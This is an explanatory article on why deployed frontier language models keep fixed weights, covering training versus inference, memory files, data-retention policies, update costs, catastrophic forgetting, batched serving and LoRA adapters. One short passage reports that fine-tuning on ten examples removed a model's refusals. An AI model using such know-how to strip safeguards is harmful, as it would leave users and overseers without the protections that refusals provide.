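# Why frontier language models are frozen at deployment

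## What is frozen when a language model is released

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The most capable ones, called frontier models, come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reach the public through products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains a model for months, stops, and then runs the result for all its customers until it has a replacement ready. Engineers call the model frozen because the numbers that determine its answers stay the same during that time, however many questions it answers.

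A released language model is called frozen because its weights stay fixed, but a product built on it can still change. ChatGPT can greet a user by name, its tone shifts from one month to the next, and OpenAI trains on users' conversations. All of this is compatible with frozen weights, but understanding why requires knowing what the weights are and what happens to them before and after release.

### Weights, training and inference

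A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called its weight. A frontier model often has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The only other part of the model is the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* likewise describes a model as large sets of numbers plus code that interprets them.

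Training sets the numbers. OpenAI illustrates it with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At the start the weights are random and so is the guess. In a single training step the network reads the words and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The training program then looks up the word that really stood in the text, say "right", and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to that word:

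L = −ln *p*

If the network gave "right" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. At 0.6 it is about 0.5. Next the program works out, for each weight separately, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Training on one sentence barely changes the weights. Over millions of sentences, "right" becomes likely, but "around" and "back" keep some probability because people write those too.

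Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, repeats only the prediction step of training. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program draws one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again. The program has no right answer to compare with the prediction, so it computes no error and leaves the weights unchanged. It discards its intermediate results when it finishes.

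At each pass, the network reads the context, which consists of the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions, and any documents or stored notes that the surrounding software has added. A reply depends on the weights, the context and some randomness in sampling. A user's messages change the context but not the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this holds even when the user tells the model that it did a good job. Running a training step on a live conversation is mathematically possible, but developers choose not to do it.

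### From pretraining to the next version

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for some code, and the code calls a function that a software library's maintainers removed in March. The programmer says the function is gone and names its replacement, and the assistant rewrites the code correctly. Going through the model's development and use in order shows where the mistake came from and what happens to the correction.

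The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text. In pretraining, they run the training step over this text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the base model useful through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward score. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Pretraining and post-training both change the weights. The programmer had trouble because the weights reflect the text used in training, so if the developer gathered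 that text in January, they reflect a library that still had the old function.

After training, the developer stops adjusting the weights and chooses one saved copy, called a checkpoint, to release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freezing is easy to miss. In practice, these steps can overlap. Anthropic tested partly trained checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the final one, according to a passage from its system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But the tests that count for the release are run on a fixed checkpoint, and other work is soon tied to that checkpoint too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights, lists a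 benchmark report, a red-team review (testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off, all of which apply to one specific set of weights.

The public receives a system that contains the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and content filters. After release, the developer gathers feedback, measures how the system performs, and begins work on the next version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often avoid a second pretraining by fine-tuning the model further and connecting it to databases of recent facts. Our programmer corrects the model at this stage, when the weights in use are already fixed.

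### Where the correction can go

The correction goes first into the context, so the assistant takes it into account in every reply for the rest of the session and will probably avoid the removed function. This can look a lot like learning, but the effect ends with the session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, begins with an empty context.

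A correction carries over to a new Claude Code session only if someone writes it down. The programmer can add a line to a file named CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic recommends when the model makes the same mistake a second time. The assistant can also write its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. The software loads both into the context when a new session starts, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory. The model's weights stay exactly the same, so the notes affect it only as context. Anthropic says that the files do not enforce anything, that the model follows long files less well, and that it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules.

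Memory of this kind can still help a lot. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave frozen models an external store of written lessons and ran them four times on each of 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The baseline agent could already search about 700 policy documents. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline when it received the verified solution after each failure and wrote a rule from it, and to 1.6 times when it was told only whether it was right or wrong. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 0.248 to 0.397 with corrections. Much of the gain came from having seen the answer once, because the agents repeated the same tasks. The corrections were also always accurate, while real customers are sometimes wrong. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Because the lessons were text,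 any model could use them, and each model did better when it read the store that the other had built.

For the same reason, memories can be kept when the model is replaced. OpenAI lets users' earlier conversations and the background they have shared carry over to newer models. A wrong note is also easy to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that one can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

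The third destination is a log on the company's servers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that people on its consumer plans would choose whether their chats and coding sessions may help train future Claude models. If our programmer agrees, Anthropic keeps the session for five years; otherwise it keeps it for 30 days, according to its *Data usage*. It does not train on business customers' sessions unless they opt in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a similar policy, under which the company may train on individual users' data unless they opt out and on business customers' data only if they opt in. Coding assistants also record which suggestions people accept, as *Position* (2026) notes. Deployed agents mostly don't go on learning from such signals, but the paper argues that they should.

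The log can affect the weights of later models only. If the developer selects this session for training, and the model learns the correction about the library, some future model will use the new function unprompted. This may take months, and the programmer will have no way to tell whether the correction played any part. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out stops future use of a user's chats, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training.

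### What changes around the weights

Companies often change their products without changing the model. The easiest part to edit is the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every context. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational. Companies can also change settings, such as how long a model thinks. The same notes show that in January OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at some settings, and accidentally also shortened it at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thinking. OpenAI fixed the mistake on 4 February, after more than three weeks.

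Retrieval also changes replies, because the software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the context. If the assistant had looked up the library's current documentation, our programmer would have had nothing to correct.

A developer can release one set of weights as two products by using different safety filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone; organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Filters can also be combined with routing, in which software chooses which of several models will answer. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions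 on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user in one of those sessions could see the behaviour change mid-conversation although both models were frozen.

A change in behaviour is poor evidence of a change in weights. A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant under the same name, having trained it to recognise signs of distress more accurately. In June 2025, the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Sometimes an outsider cannot tell whether the weights changed. In its notes on the GPT-5.5 Instant update of 28 May 2026, OpenAI mentioned easier reading and fewer bullet points but did not say whether these came from new weights or new instructions.

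### Three questions behind one word

A language model is frozen, in the sense used here, if its weights do not change through use, so answering one person does not alter the weights that answer the next. Much confusion about frozen models comes from mixing this up with the separate questions of how often the developer replaces the weights and whether all users share one set.

| Arrangement | Do weights change through use? | When are they replaced? | Do users share one set? |
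|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly release | No | About once a year, under a new name | Yes |
| Silent update | No | At the developer's discretion, under the same name | Yes |
| Weekly shared update | No, though logged use can shape the next set | Every week | Yes |
| Personal copy that learns | Yes | Little by little, as the person uses it | No |

Most people picture a new model being released about once a year. If a programmer corrects the model, the correction may be kept in a log for a year or so, and may then reach all users through the next release. Developers also update some models without changing their names. This may shorten the wait, but the weights are still frozen between updates. Because the name then no longer identifies one set of weights, developers also sell dated snapshots, which are fixed versions that a business can rely on.

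Weekly shared updates, which change the one set of weights that everyone receives, make it harder to say whether a model is frozen. If a company trains on last week's sessions and ships the result on Monday, one programmer's correction can change the code that strangers get a few days later. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened the interval between updates to about five hours. Such a product appears to learn from its users, but each set of weights is frozen while it is in use. The developer can still test or discard a new set before anyone uses it, though shorter intervals leave less time to do so.

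Developers can personalise a model with a per-user update, a change to weights that serve only one person or organisation. They can do this without copying the whole model by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a frozen model. Transformer compares the memory that one adapter needs to a short phone video. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models in this way. If a company trains an adapter once and then leaves it alone, its model is private but does not keep learning. In Titans, a Google research design, a small memory module updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input. The main model stays fixed, so only some of the system's weights are frozen.

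## What it costs to change the weights

The first explanation most people give for freezing is money. Training a model is expensive, but each answer bears little of the cost. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes training as a one-time cost that companies spread over billions of sessions. Changing the weights means paying for training again. Training also takes a great many examples to teach a model what a person would learn from one or two, so a day's work with one customer hardly improves the model. On this argument, a company that kept updating its weights would spend more than it got back.

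Each step of this argument has some merit, but "training" covers operations whose costs can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and the argument works well only for the most expensive ones.

### The price of a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so most figures are estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost over time in 2023 dollars, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. A decade ago the record was below a million dollars. By July 2026 it was in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

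The final training run, which produces the model that customers get, accounts for a small part of what a company spends on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings made an estimate possible, the final runs came to 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies.

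A better model does not always need a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its total spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The same chips also have to answer customers. Epoch AI has worked out how three companies divided their spending on compute in 2025:

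| Company and period | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, down from more than half in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative.

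For every dollar Anthropic spent on answering customers in 2025, it spent about $1.50 on research and training. If its final training runs took a tenth of that, as OpenAI's did, they added only about 15 cents. Spreading the cost over later use works very well for the final run but much less well for the research behind it, which the company has to pay for again every year. The cost of the run matters more for updating a model, because a company that has found a working recipe can reuse it without repeating the experiments that led to it.

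### Four kinds of update

Denain and Wu price a run with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

The operations are individual multiplications and additions, chip speed is the most operations a chip can do in an hour, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves. A run of 10²⁵ operations on chips rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 25% utilisation and a rent of $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $22 million. These inputs are all within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. For a model of fixed size, the number of operations is proportional to the number of tokens it trains on, so the token count gives a fair first estimate of what an update costs.

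Full retraining starts again from random weights. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

Continued pretraining runs the same training step on newer text but starts from the current weights. Developers can mix the new text with a sample of the old. If the mixture came to 150 billion tokens, the update would cost about 1% of the original run. *Transformer* therefore goes too far in treating every update as a full retraining on old and new data together.

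Fine-tuning can be far cheaper still. A million examples of a thousand tokens each make a billion tokens, one fifteen-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the full run. If the full run cost $1 billion, one pass over those examples would cost about $67,000 in compute. Staff, discarded attempts and testing are extra, and may well cost more than the compute.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model has to produce its own attempts before the training program can score them, often many attempts at one task, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation costs two to five times as much as in pretraining or fine-tuning.

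Companies also decide how much reinforcement learning to do, and more of it keeps helping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that performance on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If so, every doubling of training brings the same gain, and extending a long run by 1% brings only about 1.4% of that gain. A small update that only adds more of the same training is cheap but achieves very little. It is worth its cost when it teaches the model something new, such as the fact that a library's maintainers removed a function in March.

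### Spreading the cost over use

Suppose a company serves T tokens a year and changes its weights n times a year at a cost of F dollars each time. Every token then has to carry

n × F ÷ T

A single $1 billion training run, spread over 10¹⁵ tokens served, costs $1 per million tokens. Twelve full runs a year raise that to $12, because each model serves only a twelfth of the traffic. If the company instead does one full run and twelve rounds of fine-tuning, each at 1% of the run's cost, the fine-tuning adds 12 cents to the original $1.

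| Updates in a year | Cost of each | Total for the year | Added per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 full run | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 |
| 12 full runs | $1 billion | $12 billion | $12 |
| 12 small updates | $10 million | $120 million | $0.12 |
| 1,752 small updates (one every five hours) | $10 million | $17.5 billion | $17.52 |
| 1,752 very small updates | $68,500 | $120 million | $0.12 |

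All of these numbers are illustrative, and the 1% is a guess, because developers don't usually publish the price of such updates. At 10%, the monthly updates would add $1.20. Traffic matters just as much, since a company that served a hundredth as many tokens would pay a hundred times as much per token for the same update.

A large developer could conceivably afford the $12 billion for monthly full runs, but it would be a very poor use of the money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on chips and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Twelve full runs would take about 30% of that, and twelve small updates about 0.3%. Each full run would reprocess trillions of tokens from the previous run to add a month of new text. Since pretraining takes weeks or months, the company would also need to do several runs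 in parallel on separate sets of chips.

Chips that are relearning old text can't serve customers or run experiments at the same time. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute. The prospectus that the company filed before selling shares ties its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" to one supply of specialised compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

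Frequent retraining from scratch is therefore too expensive, but frequent updates can be affordable if each one gets smaller as they become more frequent.

### Why one person's work teaches the weights so little

Updates that take little compute are worth making only if they teach the model something, and models learn slowly from small changes to their weights. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, more than any human reads or hears, yet the finished model adapts quickly to whatever is in its context, which Amodei concedes is a puzzle.

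Training a new fact into the weights is slow partly by design. When a programmer tells the assistant that a function has been replaced, one training step on that exchange makes the new function slightly more probable in similar sentences. A much larger step might teach the model the new name at once, but it would also disturb unrelated predictions. Developers therefore take small steps, and the model needs many examples before it uses the new name reliably. The examples show the function in different programs and word the question in different ways.

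Patel's essay offers a measure of how differently context and weights store what a model reads. While Llama 3 70B reads, it keeps intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can draw on them. Each of its 80 layers keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes a number, which makes 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB, per token. For pretraining, the sum is 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens:

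(70 × 10⁹ × 16) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The first figure is about 35 million times the second.

This comparison covers only storage, though, which isn't the same as learning. Llama 3 chooses among roughly 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify the one it has read. The other 2.6 million bits hold results about how that token relates to the text before it, and many of them are redundant. Pretraining text is also very repetitive, so an average over all tokens is a poor guide to how well the model retains any one fact. Still, the comparison shows that context keeps everything but uses a lot of memory, while the weights keep a faint trace of each token, so a lesson has to recur before the model learns it. At 320 KB per token, a context of about 430,000 tokens would take up as much memory as the model's weights, and every user needs a separate one. Newer designs compress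 this store, but it still grows as the model reads.

A few examples can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that training on ten examples removed a model's refusals, and training on ten more restored them. But the model could already both refuse and comply, so the examples only changed which it did. A few examples may not be enough to teach it a skill it lacks. Patel's essay argues that one session may give a person more than enough to learn from and still be too little to make a model more capable.

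The essay's example of a product that does learn from use is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code. It learns only to predict which edits programmers will accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. A programmer making a thousand requests a day would take about 1,100 years to make that many.

Ordinary work is also hard to train on. A developer can train a model on a coding task by giving a thousand copies of the model the same software project with the same missing feature and comparing the results. But a user's negotiation with a supplier happens once, and it may take months to learn whether it went well. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that even shopping on Amazon is hard to rehearse this way, because the company would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout.

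All of this is a much bigger problem for private lessons than for common ones. Everyone who uses the library runs into the removed function, so thousands of sessions contain the same correction, and pooling them can give a useful update. But one firm's rule for naming its files appears only in that firm's sessions. Training on them would either give a weak lesson to a model that other firms also use or produce a separate version for that firm, which adds serving costs.

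### Forgetting adds to the bill

A model's skills share the same weights, so training on something new can damage what the model could already do. Researchers saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the new examples. If the training data includes no old examples, that error doesn't reflect any decline in the old answers.

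Zheng and colleagues measured how fast a language model forgets old facts when it is trained on new ones. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it until it answered questions about those people almost perfectly. Next they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, out of the tens of thousands in a full round of fine-tuning, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

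Most of the knowledge was still in the model. When the researchers briefly trained the damaged model on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. Even at the end of the new training, they could recover 96%. They think the new training had undone the model's way of getting from a question to a stored fact, but had erased few of the facts. Users would get wrong answers in either case.

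Developers can prevent much of the damage by rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. But every rehearsed token costs as much as a new one. Adding one old example for each new one doubles the cost of the update, from 12 cents in the example above to 24. Rehearsing a fifth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set would take 3 trillion tokens, and doing that every month would add $2.40 per million tokens. Skipping the old data avoids this cost, but the best such method that Zheng and colleagues tried reached only 44% accuracy, compared with 11% for plain sequential training.

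How much rehearsal a frontier model needs is not public. The experiment used invented facts and trained on the new people alone, which is about the harshest way to update a model, and the quick recovery suggests that modest rehearsal may prevent much of the forgetting. Forgetting therefore multiplies the cost of an update, probably by a small number. Developers also can't test only the new skill after an update, because the update may have damaged unrelated abilities.

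### Lessons that the next model discards

Suppose a company trains a thousand small lessons from its customers into its current model, then releases a successor a few months later. If it trained the successor from fresh random weights, the lessons don't carry over, because they exist as slight changes to the old model's weights, and no weight in one model corresponds to any particular weight in the other. An adapter doesn't carry over either, since it corrects the outputs of one specific set of weights. To keep the lessons, the company has to train the successor on the customer sessions they came from. But the successor would have learned them from those sessions even without the earlier update, which only made the lessons available a few months sooner. If the company has deleted the sessions, as Anthropic does after 30 days when a user declines to share them for training, it can't train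 the successor on them.

A change to a model's weights is often useful for only a few months before the model is replaced. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and by January 2026 was adjusting the instructions of GPT-5.2. If a company replaces its model every six months and lessons arrive at a steady rate, the average lesson has three months to justify the expense of training it in. Written notes can stay useful longer because the next model can read them.

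The argument is weaker when releases share a base. Companies often make the next version by training the current one further, so earlier updates carry over, except for what the model forgets during the new training. Denain and Wu think companies probably build some of the models they sell privately this way, with a little extra training on top of a public model.

A short life also matters less when many people benefit. If the $67,000 fine-tuning run from earlier saved a million programmers one minute each on its first day, it would recover its cost that day, even if their time were worth only about four dollars an hour. An adapter for one person has to recover its cost from that person alone, and the company has to train it again for every new base model.

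## Why one set of weights serves millions of users

After a company trains a change into a model's weights, it still has to run the model, and the cost per reply depends on how many people use the same weights. A server that writes 64 replies at once can cost little more to run than a server that writes one, as long as all 64 replies come from the same weights. The company would lose that saving if it gave each user a personal copy of the model, but not if it gave everyone the same update.

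### From a question to a reply

A chip works quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of this memory and reads it at 3.35 TB a second. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least two of these chips. If the operator rounds each weight to one byte, the model shrinks to 70 GB and just fits on one. The largest models need many more. *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), the release page of a weight-loading tool from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes servers that each spread the trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 over 16 chips. The operator loads the weights when the server starts, and every later request uses the copy already in memory.

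*InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on a request into two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole context in parallel, and one request can keep a chip busy. During decoding, they write the reply one token at a time, and it takes tens or hundreds of simultaneous requests to keep a chip busy.

As a model reads a conversation, the server stores intermediate results so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Engineers call this store the key-value (KV) cache. Each conversation has its own, which takes up 320 KB per token in Llama 3 70B.

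Users can share part of the cache. Thousands of requests may open with the same system prompt, and the server can process that prompt once, keep its cache, and start each request from there. The cache for a 10,000-token prompt takes up about 3.3 GB in Llama 3 70B, however many people use it. The server can also keep a conversation's cache while the user thinks about a reply. These savings depend on the weights staying the same, because different weights would produce a different cache.

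### What a batch saves

To write one token, a chip has to multiply by every weight in the model, so it has to read every weight from its memory. For the 70 GB model on one H100:

3.35 TB per second ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 readings per second

One person can therefore get at most 48 tokens a second, and the processor spends most of its time waiting for the memory. But once a weight has arrived, the chip can use it for many replies before fetching the next. With 64 replies in progress, each pass through the weights yields 64 tokens, and the chip produces up to about 3,000 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $11.60 when it handles one reply at a time and 18 cents when it handles 64.

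Memory limits the size of the batch, because every conversation in it needs room for its cache. An H100 that holds 70 GB of weights has 10 GB left, enough for about 30,000 tokens, or fewer than 500 for each of 64 users. Operators therefore spread the model over more chips than the weights alone require. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, enough for the weights and about 27,000 tokens per user.

Arithmetic is the other limit. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, put both limits into one estimate in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*:

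time per step = the larger of B × A ÷ F and (W + B × C) ÷ M

Here B is the number of replies in the batch, W the size of all the weights, A the size of the weights that one token uses, and C the size of one conversation's cache. M is the speed at which the chip reads memory, and F is the speed at which it can multiply by weights it has already read. W is the only size not multiplied by B, because the whole batch shares the work of reading the weights, while the rest of the work grows with each added user.

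On most current chips, F is about 300 times M. If every token uses every weight, the processor is fully busy at a batch of roughly 300, and a larger batch takes proportionally longer without making tokens cheaper. Pope's estimate at this point ignores cache reads, which also use memory bandwidth, so the best batch is somewhat larger.

Many of the newest large models are sparse, and for them the best batch is larger still. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek V3, a token uses about 37 billion of roughly 700 billion weights. That saves much of the arithmetic, but the replies in a batch need different experts, so the server still reads almost all of the weights at every step. It needs more users in each batch to keep the processor busy during that reading. Pope estimated the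 ratio of all weights to active ones as 8, based on 32 active experts out of 256, and got a batch of about 2,400. DeepSeek V3's weight counts give a ratio of 19 and a batch nearer 5,700.

Such a model also needs many chips. Pope describes one layer of 256 experts spread over 64 chips, four experts to a chip, with all the chips in one rack because the links between racks are about eight times slower than the links inside one. The rack costs the same to run whether it serves one person or two thousand. A batch starts every 15 to 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full, so a user waits at most about 40 milliseconds for the next token. With 2,000 replies in each batch, the rack produces about 128,000 tokens a second. Pope recalled that Google's Gemini handles hundreds of millions of tokens a second, so a big developer can easily fill its batches.

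Customers can already pay more to have their requests processed in smaller batches. Several coding products sell a fast mode that costs six times as much and runs two and a half times as fast, and Pope attributes the difference mainly to batch size.

Batching works because the weights stay fixed while the server uses them. If each reply changed the weights, the next user's token would need different weights, and the server could no longer serve both users with one read of the weights from memory.

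### A full copy for one person

Suppose the company gives our programmer a private copy of Llama 3 70B and trains each correction into it. Storing the copy is the smaller problem. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of adapter methods, compares storing N full copies of a model with storing one model and N adapters. Chen, Ruan and colleagues give sizes of 140 GB for the model and 1.05 GB for an adapter. At those sizes, a thousand personal copies take up 140 TB, while a thousand adapters and the model they share take up about 1.2 TB. Disks can hold either, but keeping everything in chip memory would take 1,750 H100s for the copies and 15 for the adapters and their shared model.

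The larger problem is that the programmer's copy serves only one person, so its requests can't be batched with other users' requests. Dwarkesh Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a person served alone "might suffer a 100x+ compute efficiency penalty" if what the model learns requires changes to the full weights and doesn't fit in an adapter.

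Pope's formula offers a way to check the number. Dividing the bytes that a chip reads per token for a lone user by the bytes it reads per token in a full batch gives

penalty = (W + C) ÷ (W ÷ B + C)

The weight and cache sizes in the table below come from Chen, Ruan and colleagues. The full batch is 300 for Llama 3 70B, which uses all its weights for every token, and 3,000 for Qwen3 30B, a sparse model that uses about a tenth of its weights for each token.

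| Length of the conversation | Penalty, Llama 3 70B | Penalty, Qwen3 30B (sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 180 times | 550 times |
| About 10,000 tokens | 40 times | 65 times |
| About 100,000 tokens | 5 times | 8 times |

Patel's figure holds for short conversations but is too high for long ones. With a long context, most memory reads are of the user's own cache, which other requests in a batch cannot share, so serving one user alone loses less efficiency. Designs that compress the cache or read only part of it, such as DeepSeek V3, raise the penalty again. The penalty applies only to tokens the model writes. Prefill runs at full efficiency even for a single request, and a coding assistant reads far more tokens than it writes.

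But the figures in the table hold only if someone else can use the chips whenever our programmer stops to think. If the company reserves the chips for the programmer, one H100 at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month, and the 16 needed for a model the size of Kimi-K2 cost more than $23,000. If it loads the copy on demand, it has to move a terabyte of weights before the reply can start, which takes about 14 seconds with Moonshot's tool.

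The penalty falls quickly as the group grows. The formula suggests that with 64 conversations of 10,000 tokens in progress, a private copy of Llama 3 70B costs about one and a half times as much per token as a full batch, and a private copy of Qwen3 30B about twice as much. A hundred programmers who each have an agent running could reach 64 conversations during working hours. One person running ten agents at once also shares each reading of the weights ten ways. Patel concludes that personal weights favour large organisations, since a company whose staff and agents keep thousands of conversations going can fill a batch for its own copy, but the formula suggests that far fewer conversations are enough.

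### Adapters that share one model

An adapter avoids most of this by leaving the large set of weights alone. For a layer with a grid of weights W, the usual kind, LoRA, stores two thin grids A and B, and the layer computes

output = x × W + (x × A) × B

where x is the layer's input. Every user in the batch needs x × W with the same W, so the chips can do that part together. They compute the second part separately for each user and add it on. If W is 8,192 numbers wide and 8,192 high, it holds about 67 million weights. With A and B each 64 numbers wide on their short side, a size called rank 64, the adapter holds about one million. The extra arithmetic is therefore about a sixty-fourth of the original.

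A company that serves a single customer can avoid the adapter's extra computation by adding A × B into W beforehand. But this creates a full private copy of the weights, so that customer's requests can no longer be batched with other customers' requests. To keep the batch, the server has to leave the adapters separate, and their multiplications then don't fit into the single large operation that chips do best, because each user's adapter contains different numbers.

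*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced a GPU program that does these small multiplications for many adapters at once, so one copy of the base model can serve them all. On the same number of GPUs, it had 12 times the throughput of existing serving systems and added 2 milliseconds per token. Later that year, *S-LoRA* (2023) described a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine.

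Serving slows when a batch uses many different adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of adapters in it from 8 to 128. The time per step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 for Mistral 7B, so throughput fell by more than half. Part of the slowdown comes from the standard serving software, which prepares work for all 256 requests for every adapter, even when an adapter has only a few. The chip then spends time discarding the empty slots. Sizing the work to the largest group of requests sharing an adapter cut the time for the adapter step by about 28%.

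Li and colleagues also found that the base model can often finish a reply alone once the adapter has handled the prompt and the first few tokens. On a set of medical questions, dropping 92% of Llama's adapter steps lowered accuracy by 0.63 percentage points. Dropping the adapter early reduced accuracy more on school mathematics and science questions. Combined with the tighter scheduling, this method gave up to three times the throughput of the standard software, with an average relative loss in accuracy of 2.89%. These models are small, and a batch in which every request has its own adapter, as with personalized models, would be harder to serve than anything in the experiment.

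Memory is a greater worry for sparse models. Chen, Ruan and colleagues put a rank-64 adapter at 1.05 GB for Llama 3 70B but 6.18 GB for Qwen3 30B. The Qwen adapter is larger, at about a tenth the size of its model, because each expert needs its own small grids. As a result, 100 GB of chip memory can hold 95 of the Llama adapters but only 16 of the Qwen ones. A smaller rank shrinks the adapter in proportion, and the phone-video comparison applies to an adapter of about rank 8 on a model like Llama.

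If an adapter isn't in memory when its user sends a question, the request has to wait, and the server runs a smaller batch. Chen, Ruan and colleagues tested this with 256 adapters on four servers running Mixtral 8x7B. They aimed for a first token within a quarter of a second, but when only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds. They then moved the adapters to a separate server that all copies of the base model could reach, and the same chips met their response-time targets at about three times the request rate.

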